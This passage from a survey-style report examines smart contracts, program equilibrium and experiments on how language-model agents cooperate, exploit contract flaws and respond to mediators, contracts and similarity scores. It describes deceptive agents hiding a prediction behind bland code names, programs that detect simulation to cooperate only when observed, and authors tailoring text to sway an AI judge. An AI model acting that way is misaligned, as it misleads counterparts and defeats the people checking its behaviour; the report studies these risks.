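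Threats of this kind can also produce collusion. *Side Contract Commitment Attacks on Blockchains* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2023) describes how one user could get a transaction processed almost free and force the other users into a lottery for the remaining space. All the users gain, at the expense of the operators who collect the fees. *Optimal MEV Extraction Using Absolute Commitments* (Landis and Schwartzbach, 2024) models operators who charge customers for processing trades. If waiting for the next operator costs a customer 10% of a trade's value, the first operator can normally charge no more than that 10%. But if the first operator commits to undercut any rival that refuses to set an exorbitant price, it can take the whole value. Landis and Schwartzbach thought current blockchains were too limited to run this attack, but worried that future ones might not be.

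### Mistakes that stay in the code

Most losses from contract code occur because the code does something its authors did not intend. The DAO was a venture capital fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in its code to take more than four million units of Ethereum's currency, then worth about $60 million. Most of Ethereum's users adopted a changed version of the ledger that undid the theft. Those who refused kept the old version, now called Ethereum Classic.

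The reversal saved the investors, but it also showed that a blockchain's users can revoke an "irrevocable" contract if enough of them agree. Smaller victims can't expect such a reversal. In November 2025 an attacker used a rounding error to steal more than $120 million from Balancer, an application for trading cryptocurrencies (Xiao, Killian and colleagues, Anthropic, December 2025). Often nobody can even correct the code. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 cases in which attackers exploited a contract, and the contract was designed to allow updates in only 153 of them.

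### Facts that the program cannot check

The two-deposit escrow can compare a file with its hash, but no program on a blockchain can check by itself whether a builder has repaired a roof. It has to rely on an oracle, which is a person, sensor or program that reports outside facts. If the report is false, the contract pays the wrong party. Even prices from elsewhere on the same blockchain can be unreliable. Huang and colleagues classed 23% of their cases as price manipulation, in which an attacker distorts a price that the contract uses.

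Suppose two AI companies put deposits into a contract, and either company loses its deposit if it exceeds an agreed limit on training. The contract cannot detect violations itself, so inspectors would have to report them, but once they did, the penalty would be certain. In the earlier example, a violator gained 10 if undetected and lost 40 if caught, so inspectors had to catch 20% of violations to deter them. If the penalty had only a 50% chance of being collected, a violator would expect to lose only 20 when caught, and inspectors would have to catch 33%. The automatic penalty brings the figure back to 20%, but it also gives both companies a stronger reason to corrupt the inspectors.

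### Cases that nobody foresaw

No contract can list everything that might happen. Ordinary contracts allow for this with flexible words such as "reasonable", and people often overlook a breach when insisting on their rights would do more harm. In *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility* (2017), the legal scholar Jeremy Sklaroff argued that automation removes this flexibility, so the parties must work out precise terms in advance and will find them difficult to change later.

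The sociologist Karen Levy argues in *Book-Smart, Not Street-Smart* (2017) that people use contracts to manage relationships as well as to settle who owes what. They include terms that they know no court would enforce, leave others vague on purpose, and choose not to enforce some that they could. A program that always enforces its terms only settles who owes what.

One of the AI companies might need to exceed the contract's limit briefly to fix a dangerous fault in a model already in use. The program would take that company's deposit even if its rival had no objection. The contract could include a waiver that both companies must sign, but the rival could then demand payment for its signature.

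### Who holds the keys

Developers can make mistakes fixable by letting the holder of a special key replace the contract's code, but everyone else must then trust the key holder. If the seller in the two-deposit escrow held such a key, the seller could rewrite the contract to pay itself the full $140 held in escrow.

Dividing a key among many people reduces this risk but does not remove it. Chainflip, a service for swapping cryptocurrencies, gives each of its 150 operators part of a signing key, requires 100 of them to approve a transaction, and replaces the key every three days. White reports in *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* that an attacker still took $12 million in a transaction that carried the key's signature.

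Keys and the people who hold them now seem to be a bigger weakness than contract code. *Crypto Hack Losses Triple in 2026* (Francis, 2026) put losses from cryptocurrency hacks at $2.51 billion in 2025 and $8.74 billion in 2026 up to early November. *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026) reported that Binance, an exchange that holds its customers' money, blamed the October theft on a developer's compromised laptop. Without that theft, the 2026 total is about $2.4 billion, close to the figure for 2025.

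These totals are rough and cover much more than smart contracts. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) compared one count of $1.28 billion over 268 incidents with another of $1.18 billion over 107. For services built mainly on smart contracts, Whale Alert's *DeFi losses hit $1.3 billion in 2026* (2026) attributed a growing share of thefts to compromised keys, faulty links between blockchains and social engineering (tricking people into giving access). Rivas (2026), in *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, reported that breaches of wallets, which store owners' keys, made up 77% of that month's losses. Even a well-written contract that can stop a seller from cheating a buyer does not prevent an outsider from deceiving whoever holds the keys.

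### What AI has changed

AI agents have become good at finding flaws in contracts, and they do it cheaply. Xiao and colleagues tested ten models on simulated copies of 405 contracts that attackers had robbed between 2020 and 2025. Together, the models successfully attacked 207. Some of these attacks may have been in the models' training data, so the team separately examined 34 contracts robbed after that data ended. The models succeeded on 19 of these and took $4.6 million in simulated money, although two contracts accounted for 92% of it. A year earlier, models succeeded on 2% of such cases.

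The researchers also had two models examine 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, so a thief would barely have made a profit. Four days after the models found one of these flaws, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

AI agents improved further in later tests. EVMbench, which OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released in February 2026, contains 120 flaws from professional audits. The best agent exploited 72% of them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. The Paypers reported that a model from about six months earlier exploited 32%. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) found that at least four of the flaws rated as serious could not be exploited in practice, so the scores are not exact.

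Repairing contracts has proved harder than attacking them. In CyberChainBench, published in June 2026, the best agent scored 44% on attacks and 23% on repairs. Its repairs stopped the original attack in 48% of cases, but half of those repairs also blocked legitimate transactions. Another agent's repairs stopped 99% of attacks but left the contract working properly in 1% of cases. Models released since then probably score higher on both tasks.

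Defenders have one cost advantage. At GPT-5's rate of success, a thief had to spend $1,738 examining about 1,400 contracts to find one worth robbing, while a developer can examine one contract for $1.22. The developer has to do this before publication because most contracts cannot be changed afterwards. Even then, a model released a year later may find a flaw that today's models miss.

Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee by proving mathematically that code does what its specification requires. Landis and Schwartzbach wrote in 2023 that it is laborious and that developers do it for very few contracts. AI systems that can write computer-checked proofs should make it much less laborious. But a proof cannot correct a bad specification, and usually does not cover strategic behaviour. The two-deposit escrow could pass such a check, since it pays out as its designers intended, and still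 be open to the seller's threat.

AI agents are also beginning to buy and sell. Coinbase's x402 protocol lets a program pay for something as part of an ordinary web request, and Google's Agent Payments Protocol gives a seller signed evidence that a user authorised an agent's purchase. Neither protocol can verify the quality of the goods, so agents that trade with strangers will still need escrow or some way to settle disputes.

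### Putting judgement back in

An arbiter can deal with missing goods, false reports and unforeseen events, but the parties can try to persuade the arbiter. In Schwartzbach's escrow, when the wager equals the price, honesty pays more than cheating by x(1 − 2γ), where x is the price and γ is the arbiter's error rate. If a skilled liar raises the error rate from 10% to 40%, this margin falls from $80 to $20 on a $100 sale. The designer can restore the $80 margin by raising the wager and giving the winner the loser's wager too, but the wager would then have to be $600, which would keep many honest people from disputing a $100 purchase.

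An AI arbiter would be cheap enough for small disputes, but a dishonest party with a copy of the model could rehearse against it, as with the AI auditor described earlier. Suppose each version of a false story has an independent 10% chance of fooling the model, and the copy reacts as the arbiter will. A liar who tries seven versions has a 52% chance of finding one that works, which is already too high for any wager to make the escrow safe. Choosing the arbiter at random after both sides have submitted their evidence would make rehearsal harder, as would accepting only signed records as evidence.

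Appeals help when the judges make independent mistakes. If each judge errs 10% of the time, a majority of three errs 2.8% of the time. If each errs 40% of the time, the majority still errs about 35% of the time. The same lie may mislead all three judges if they are copies of one AI model.

Schwartzbach also considered replacing the arbiter with a coin toss, whose result cannot be changed by argument. The guarantee is weaker because an honest party is no more likely to win than a dishonest one. With a wager equal to the price, honest and dishonest sellers both expect to break even by fighting a dispute, so an honest seller has no financial incentive to fight a false one.

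Caps on payments require no judgement. White, in *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*, described a fund that lost nearly all of its $3.43 million within minutes, while its managers took 40 minutes to suspend withdrawals. If the contract had released no more than 5% an hour, the thieves would have got about $170,000 before the suspension. Honest customers would also have had to wait for their money. A cap also weakens deterrence in a contract that punishes violations. If the AI companies limited the penalty to 10 instead of 40, inspectors would have to catch half of all violations instead of a fifth.

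A delay before large payments gives people time to stop a theft, but someone must have the power to stop it. After the Binance theft, Slashdot's *Binance Suffers Biggest Crypto Hack In History With $6.3 Billion Affected* (2026) reported that roughly $3 billion of the affected assets had been frozen on the blockchain. Anyone with the power to freeze assets might also freeze an honest person's money by mistake, under pressure or because someone has deceived them.

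Courts can correct results that the programmers did not foresee, if they can find whoever has the money. Schwartzbach suggested using a blockchain on which a court could identify people who trade in illegal goods while everyone else stayed anonymous. Chainflip had no such way to identify the thief, so it threatened the thief with the police and offered a 10% reward for returning the money.

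## Programs that cooperate if the other program does

Parties can sometimes cooperate without signing a smart contract or any other agreement, if each leaves its decision to a program and the programs can read each other's code before they act. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) set out the standard form of such games, in which each player submits a program that receives the text of the other programs and then chooses its owner's move. A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different program while the others kept theirs.

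In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Programs that always make the same move leave the game unchanged, but a program can also base its move on the other program's code, which gives "I will cooperate if you will" an exact meaning.

### Three ways to write the condition

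The simplest such program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3. If only one does, the program defects and the other player gets at most 1. Preston McAfee described this program in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, well before Tennenholtz.

A program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself is very fragile. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that one extra space would break cooperation. Rewriting the same rule as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" would also break it. Players can avoid this by agreeing on a text beforehand, but those who write their programs separately will almost certainly end up defecting.

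*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program, FairBot, which cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. As long as FairBot's axioms are sound, no program can exploit it, because it can't prove that a defector will cooperate. It is less obvious what two FairBots will do when they meet, since each needs a proof about the other and it seems that they could just as well both defect.

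Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that two FairBots cooperate with each other. Under the theorem, proving that a statement would be true if it had a proof is enough to prove the statement itself. If the statement "both FairBots cooperate" had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would cooperate too, making the statement true. Anyone can prove this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem the statement has a proof, and both programs find it and cooperate. The argument does not work for "both defect", because FairBot's code does nothing in response to a proof of defection.

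The two FairBots can be written in different programming languages. A practical version has to limit its proof search, for instance to proofs of up to a million characters. Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that such versions still cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, scoring 3 when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a flaw and designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

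*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that finding proofs about a large neural network may be impossible. It is easier to run the other program and see what it does, but if both programs start this way, neither will finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solved this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability, e. Otherwise, it runs the other program with itself as the opponent and copies what that program does.

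When two such programs play each other, A runs B, which may run A again, and so on until one of these runs cooperates immediately. All the runs that were waiting for it then copy that move, so both players cooperate. If each run has a 0.1 chance of cooperating immediately, the chain is ten runs long on average. Oesterheld compared the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

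A program that always defects gets 5 with probability e and 1 otherwise, which averages

5e + (1 − e) = 1 + 4e.

This is no more than the 3 from cooperating as long as e is at most 1/2. But a program that defects only some of the time can do better. If e is 1/2 and the opponent tosses a coin to choose its move, Oesterheld's program cooperates three-quarters of the time, and the opponent averages 3.125. With these payoffs, e must be at most 1/3 to ensure that no program can average more than 3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a top payoff of 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to 2/3. A designer would want a much smaller e anyway, because defectors then earn less, but the simulations take longer.

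The table shows what each program earns on average against four opponents.

| | An exact copy | A reworded version of itself | Always cooperates | Always defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-copy program** | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| **Simulating program, e = 0.1** | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

Rivals who write their code separately may choose different methods. Oesterheld showed that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program cooperate with one another, although PrudentBot needs a small change because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with defectors. The exact-copy program cooperates with none of them.

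The theory does not settle how to treat partial cooperation. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how harshly to punish a program that defects 5% of the time. If e is 0.1, the simulating program would cooperate with that program 95.5% of the time, while FairBot would always defect.

Simulation also becomes harder with three players. If each program cooperates immediately with probability e = 0.1 and otherwise runs both of the others, each run starts 1.8 new runs on average, so the number of runs can grow without limit. Cooper and colleagues solved this by giving every program the same list of random numbers. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below e, and this count is its round in an imaginary series. If the count is zero, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it runs all the programs on shortened lists, which puts them in earlier rounds, and responds to what they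 did. The process must end because the list limits the number of rounds. Cooper and colleagues also proved that without a shared list, simulation cannot produce every outcome that exact-copy programs can.

### Many stable outcomes, some of them unfair

Tennenholtz proved that exact-copy programs can support a program equilibrium with any payoffs the players could reach, provided each player gets at least the lowest payoff the others could hold it to. In the prisoner's dilemma that payoff is 1, because a player who defects always gets at least 1, and the other can keep it from getting more by defecting too. Game theorists call results like Tennenholtz's folk theorems.

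The proof uses a program that specifies a move for each player and punishes anyone who submits a program with different text. Suppose the program makes B always cooperate and A cooperate only 40% of the time. A averages 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2, and B averages 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. If B submits any other program, A's program defects and B gets at most 1. B therefore does best by submitting the same program, and the unfair arrangement is stable. Mutual defection is also stable, because nobody can get more than 1 against a program that always defects.

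Readable programs make cooperation possible, but the players still have to agree on which equilibrium to play. If A can publish its program before B writes one, A can choose the program that gives it 4.2, so the parties may race to commit, as described earlier. A program equilibrium can also rest on a threat to punish. In the coin game from the section on commitment, A's program could trigger the disaster unless B submits a program that hands over the coin.

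### Revealing a secret on conditions

Readable code can reveal too much, such as the lowest price a seller would take. The seller could keep that price in a separate file, but hiding it would again make agreement harder. In 2022 Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended these games by letting players commit to disclose private information only if the other side's commitments meet certain conditions.

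In the earlier example, A and B must divide $100 and a fight costs each of them $20. Suppose there is a 30% chance that A has a secret plan that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%. Fighting is then worth $60 to A if it has the plan and $30 if it doesn't. If B offers $35, A accepts unless it has the plan, in which case they fight and B's expected gain is zero. B's average gain from this offer is 0.7 × $65 = $45.50. Offering $65 would always avoid a fight but leave B with only $35, so B offers $35 and risks a fight.

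A would like to prove that it has a plan, but B could then prepare for the plan and make the odds even again. With conditional disclosure, A's program reads B's program first. It hands over the plan only if B's program will respond by offering $65 and will pass nothing on to B's generals. B then pays $65 to an A with a plan and $35 to an A without one. They never fight, and B's average payoff rises to $56.

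DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for such games, which gives conditions under which the players can reach an efficient outcome without a mediator. The disclosed information has to be verifiable, because otherwise A could claim to have a plan when it has none. B's program must also be unable to leak what it learns, so in practice it would probably have to run in something like a secure enclave. The players may still disagree about how to share the gain, since the theorem allows many divisions.

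### Tournaments and language models

Programs written by people have made poor use of each other's code. In a 2013 tournament, entrants submitted programs that could read their opponents' source code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) recounts that the top three ignored it and played at random. Oesterheld recalled that in an early tournament, many programs searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

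Language models can read code much more flexibly. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents act through readable programs instead of a neural network, whose millions of parameters another agent can't interpret. A language model then reads the opponent's program and writes a program in response.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a player that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right about 88% of them after the researchers removed the comments and revealing class names. It was still right about 84% when they scrambled every name in the code. Models did worse on strategies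 that involve chance. Newer models would probably score higher, but the test was easier than a real negotiation in that nobody had written these strategies to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, a model called Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Each pair of agents played ten matches of ten rounds, and before each new match they could read each other's previous programs. The researchers told some agents to maximise their score, some to do so as cooperatively as possible, and some to mislead the opponent wherever it helped.

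According to another model that judged the programs, the agents told to deceive were the only ones that regularly wrote code that seemed designed to mislead. They did not score much higher than their opponents. All types of agent did best against the cooperative ones, which lost a moderate amount to the others.

One deceptive agent played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and hide this behind a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, with a comment describing the code as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". The finished program made the prediction under bland names such as "score_after", but it left out both the decoy and the comment, which the coding instructions did not allow. Poor execution may therefore partly explain why deception gained the agents little in this experiment.

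Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen to a mixed population if the more successful types spread. In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their score took over. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It is hard to know how much the ability to read each other's code contributed to the cooperation. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they soon settled on variants of tit for tat, which works without reading any code.

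A smaller experiment tested more directly whether programs can cooperate without being exact copies. Two agents based on DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs, without seeing what the other was writing. Over ten matches, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. Programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves would have defected at any difference in wording. The instructions again suggested tit for tat as a fallback, which may explain part of the result.

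### Strategies written in plain language

If a language model interprets the code, the players could also write their strategies in ordinary language. Glass tested this with nine short texts. In each round, one player (the dictator) either shares a sum equally with the other or takes it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both players' texts and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Sharing is worth 3.43 to each player, while taking it all is worth 4.11 to the dictator and nothing to the other.

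The winning strategy, Mirror, shares if the other player would share with it. It scored 59.1 in total, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking. Two other models gave the same decision as Claude in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, so the result depends little on which of the three models is the judge.

All three might still have the same bias. When Mirror meets itself, "both share" and "both take" are each consistent with its text. Löb's theorem resolves this kind of circularity for FairBot, but here the judge has to choose. In reasoning Glass published, Claude chose sharing because it considered the strategy "cooperative in nature". Glass acknowledged that this choice reflects the judge rather than the strategy.

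Players who understood each other perfectly could still clash over principles. A player using one of the nine texts takes from players who share with everyone, because their generosity helps exploiters. A player using another text takes from anyone who would take from such a generous player. Both players favour cooperation and punish selfishness, but they take from each other.

Written strategies also reintroduce persuasion. A player whom the judge considers unworthy loses 3.43, about five times the 0.68 that a dictator gives up by sharing. Authors therefore have a strong incentive to write whatever appeals to the judge. One of the nine strategies depends on whether the other text "could be described as kind, cooperative or generous", which rewards a pleasant tone. Glass's tournament banned secret signals between strategies but, as Glass noted, did not model strategies that misrepresent themselves.

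An author cannot promise to share and then take, because the judge applies the same text when the author is the dictator. But the author could write "I share with everyone who deserves it". The judge might read this generously when deciding whether the author deserves a share, and strictly when deciding whether anyone else does. An eloquent author would be better at finding such wording, so the tool is no longer purely structural by the rough test used earlier.

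### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Tennenholtz assumed that a shared computer runs the same files it compares. If the players use their own computers, A can publish the exact-copy program and secretly run one that defects. B's program finds a match and cooperates, so A gets 5 and B gets 0, less than the 1 B would have got with no code to read.

Suppose B discovers the switch in time with probability s, and then defects. A expects 5(1 − s) + s = 5 − 4s from switching and 3 from honesty, so A does better by switching unless B discovers it at least half the time. Attestation by a secure enclave can show which program is running, and a blockchain runs code that everyone can see, but both have the weaknesses described earlier. Also, if A's program takes instructions from its owner before each move, B can confirm every line and still not know what A will do.

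Simulation also requires that a program cannot detect whether it is being simulated. A program that could check the time or connect to the internet might detect this. It could then cooperate in every simulation and defect in the real game, which would give it a payoff of 5 against Oesterheld's program.

A program that reads the other side's genuine code can still be exploited if it misunderstands that code. Suppose B's program cooperates whenever a language model judges A's code to be cooperative, and the model is wrong 12% of the time. A defector then averages 1 + 4 × 0.12 = 1.48, and an honest cooperator averages 0.88 × 3 = 2.64. But A could first test defecting programs on a copy of the model, as with the AI arbiter described earlier. If A tries six versions and the model's errors are independent, A has a 54% chance of finding one that passes. This raises the defector's average to 3.14,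 which is more than the 3 an honest cooperator would earn if the model always recognised it.

When the published code is the code that runs and the reader understands it, a player gains nothing by lying about their intentions. A defector scores 1 against FairBot and 1.4 against the simulating program when e is 0.1, while a cooperator scores 3 against either.

However, collusion becomes easier, because programs can recognise their allies and defect against everyone else. Filan took part in a tournament on Manifold, a prediction market, where entrants could submit up to three programs and bet on which program would win. He realised afterwards that the best plan would have been to submit programs that cooperated only with one favourite, and to bet on that favourite. The other entrants would still have lost, even though everyone could have read the code.

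## What language models do when given these tools

The experiments with readable programs each tried a single tool, so they cannot show which tools AI agents use best. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four tools on the same games with the same models. Under repetition, the same players meet again and remember what each did. Under reputation, players get new partners each round and see each partner's record. Under mediation, players can let a third party move for them. Under contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each does.

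The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They made more than 50,000 decisions in five games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the traveller's dilemma (two sellers who gain by undercutting each other), a trust game between an investor and a business partner, and the stag hunt. The instructions told each model to maximise its own points and used labels such as "A0" in place of familiar names.

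### Delegating a move, or paying for it

In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) defined a mediator as a reliable party that can ask players for the right to move on their behalf, but cannot force them to take part, and that follows a rule fixed in advance. Suppose the mediator's rule is to cooperate for both players if both delegate, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. The table gives player A's payoff.

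| | B cooperates | B defects | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **A defects** | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **A delegates** | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Player A never does worse by delegating, and does better if player B delegates too. But if the mediator cooperated even for a lone delegator, that player would get 0 against a defector, and both players would go back to defecting.

A mediator can also favour one player. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) trained agents simpler than language models on a lopsided prisoner's dilemma in which a mediator could raise the total payoff by sacrificing one player. That player learned to defect instead of delegating, and cooperation collapsed. A mediator that had to keep both players willing to delegate did much better. Being free to refuse protects players only from a bad rule they can see. If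 player A secretly controlled the mediator, the mediator could defect for A and cooperate for B, leaving B with 0 instead of the 1 from mutual defection.

A contract in *CoopEval* attaches a payment to each move and takes effect only if every player signs. Suppose any defector must pay the other player 2. Cooperating then yields 2 and defecting yields 1 whatever the other player does, so cooperation is the better choice, as it was with the fine described earlier. Because both must sign, neither player can impose a one-sided pledge like the one that backfired in Chicken.

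Tewolde and colleagues proved that each of the four tools can support, in equilibrium, any outcome that all players strictly prefer to an equilibrium of the original game, using only threats the players would have reason to carry out. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough chance of another round, and the proof for reputation needs full records that include how past partners behaved.

In the experiments, the chance of another round was 80%, which makes four more rounds on average. A player who defects gains 1 once. If the partner then defects in every later round, the first player loses an average of 4. The models saw only the last three rounds, but a player punished for three rounds would still lose an average of 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95, so cooperation should still leave a player better off. But the theorem does not guarantee that players will cooperate, because mutual defection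 remains an equilibrium under all four tools.

### How the tools compared

For mediation and contracts, each model proposed a design and then voted for every proposal it approved of. The game then used the proposal with the most votes. The table shows average scores over the four games other than the stag hunt, on a scale where 0 is the payoff if all players defect and 1 is the payoff if all cooperate.

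| Tool | Six models in equal numbers | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

Without a tool, the newer models nearly always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but less often in the public goods game.

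The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps. The simulation could not cover reputation, where partners keep changing. With no tool, selection removed GPT-4o, the one model that sometimes cooperated. With repetition, mediation or contracts, selection favoured cooperation.

These near-perfect scores need some caution, because selection changed the mix of models without changing how any of them behaved. Under mediation, GPT-4o scored 0.243 and Gemini with reasoning scored 0.868. The simulation reached its high scores by making the weaker models rare, but real users may keep a weak model because it is cheap or because they do not know it is losing.

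Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, so a group with a high average score can include a signatory who would have done better without the contract. In the public goods game, each player gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if none do. With contracts, Qwen averaged 1.78 and Claude 0.85, less than Claude would have got if everyone had defected. The average over all models was 1.44, so the groups must have cooperated most of the time, and most of the gap between Qwen and Claude probably came from contract payments. Claude's result varied widely between repetitions. Tewolde and colleagues attributed the problem to Claude sometimes being too nice, and reported that it usually disappeared after selection.

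### Why contracts may have come first

All four tools can support cooperation in theory, so the differences in results probably depend on how well the models used them. Tewolde suggested in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that contracts did best because of "strategic legibility", which is how easily an agent can see what a tool changes and use that to make a good decision. A contract states the new payoffs, and with a mediator the agent only has to decide whether to delegate. With a reputation system, the agent has to work out what a stranger's history implies.

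The reputation results fit this explanation. Models did worse when they saw more of the history, although the theorem relies on the fuller history. In the prisoner's dilemma, cutting the fuller history from three rounds to two raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54. The models mentioned uncertainty about the other players in 58% of their reasoning under reputation, far more than under any other tool. They were also less likely to cooperate with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record.

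The stag hunt fits less well, because every tool except contracts solved it for GPT-4o and Qwen. Contracts may be easy to understand only for capable models.

Tewolde also warned that the study tested only one or two versions of each tool, so the ranking may not hold for other versions. The voting stage may have helped mediation and contracts by filtering out bad designs. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other player did, and one sound proposal was often enough. The reputation systems had no stage where players could agree on what counts as bad conduct.

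### Reasoning without a tool

Better reasoning does not seem to replace these tools. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) found that GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of 100 single-round prisoner's dilemmas, while o1, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering, cooperated in 16. When they made GPT-4o reason through 15 steps in a public goods game, its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33%.

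The models also played in groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of only GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, and those partners gradually cooperated less.

The size of the effect varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated 100 times without extended thinking and 96 times with it, while DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only three times without explicit reasoning. The newer models in *CoopEval* defected whether or not they reasoned first. Tewolde and colleagues speculated that this is because developers now train all models on written reasoning, including those that answer directly. They also told the models to maximise points, which pushed them towards defection.

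The same self-interest favours cooperation once a tool changes the payoffs. When models cooperated under the four tools, they most often cited their own payoff and what a rational opponent would do. They seldom mentioned the group's welfare.

### Cooperation based on a meaningless score

Another possible tool is a score that shows two agents how similarly they make decisions. Suppose A believes that B will make the same choice as A with probability s, and will otherwise defect. A expects 2s from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating looks better when s is above 50%. This reasoning is controversial because A's choice does not cause B's, and an agent that counts only the effects of its own choice will defect even against an exact copy of itself.

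In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues gave nine models similarity scores before a single prisoner's dilemma. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the switch to cooperation happening by a score of 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but never at 100%, and GPT-4o chose largely at random.

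The researchers then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included tests of moral judgement, personality and expert knowledge, as well as coin tosses and dice rolls that an outside process made for each agent, ignoring anything the agent produced. The source made little difference to how much the models cooperated. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the coins or dice matched perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to the random scores much as they did to the others.

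The wording of the score affected some models more than its source did. Gemma stopped cooperating when the researchers described a pair as 10% different instead of 90% similar, and with the new wording it cooperated only when the reported difference was zero. A skilled negotiator could therefore get more cooperation from the same number than an unskilled one, so for these models the score fails the rough test for a structural tool.

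A dishonest party could easily exploit this. Suppose A shows B a made-up score of 90%, and B cooperates. A defects and gets 3, while B gets 0. Without the score, both would have defected and received 1. A needs to know nothing about B except that B trusts such scores. Kundu and colleagues warned that an ungrounded score may work merely as a "persuasive label", and advised against using scores that agents cannot verify.

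Verifying the score would not solve the problem if the score measured the wrong thing. Even if the coin tosses were genuine and the percentage correct, B would have no reason to trust A. Letting the models judge similarity themselves did not solve this either. On a very hard academic exam, their answers rarely matched, but they still rated themselves as highly similar after reading each other's answers and explanations. They nearly always defected when given scores based on matching answers, averaging 1.02 points, but averaged 1.62 when given their own ratings.

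The best similarity scores based on matching answers achieved about 72% of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma. Kundu and colleagues ranked them second among the tools tested so far, just above mediation, but compared this result with the other tools' averages over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, contracts achieved 84%, mediation 83% and repetition 77%, which would put the similarity scores fourth. Both rankings are rough because the two studies also used different models.

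### What the games left out

*CoopEval* tested whether models can use tools that work perfectly. Every player knew all the payoffs, the mediator always followed its published rule, and the program running the game collected every contract payment. No player could fake a record, bribe the mediator or lie about what an outcome was worth to it. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the tools would perform against a deceptive opponent, and the similarity experiments give reason to expect problems.

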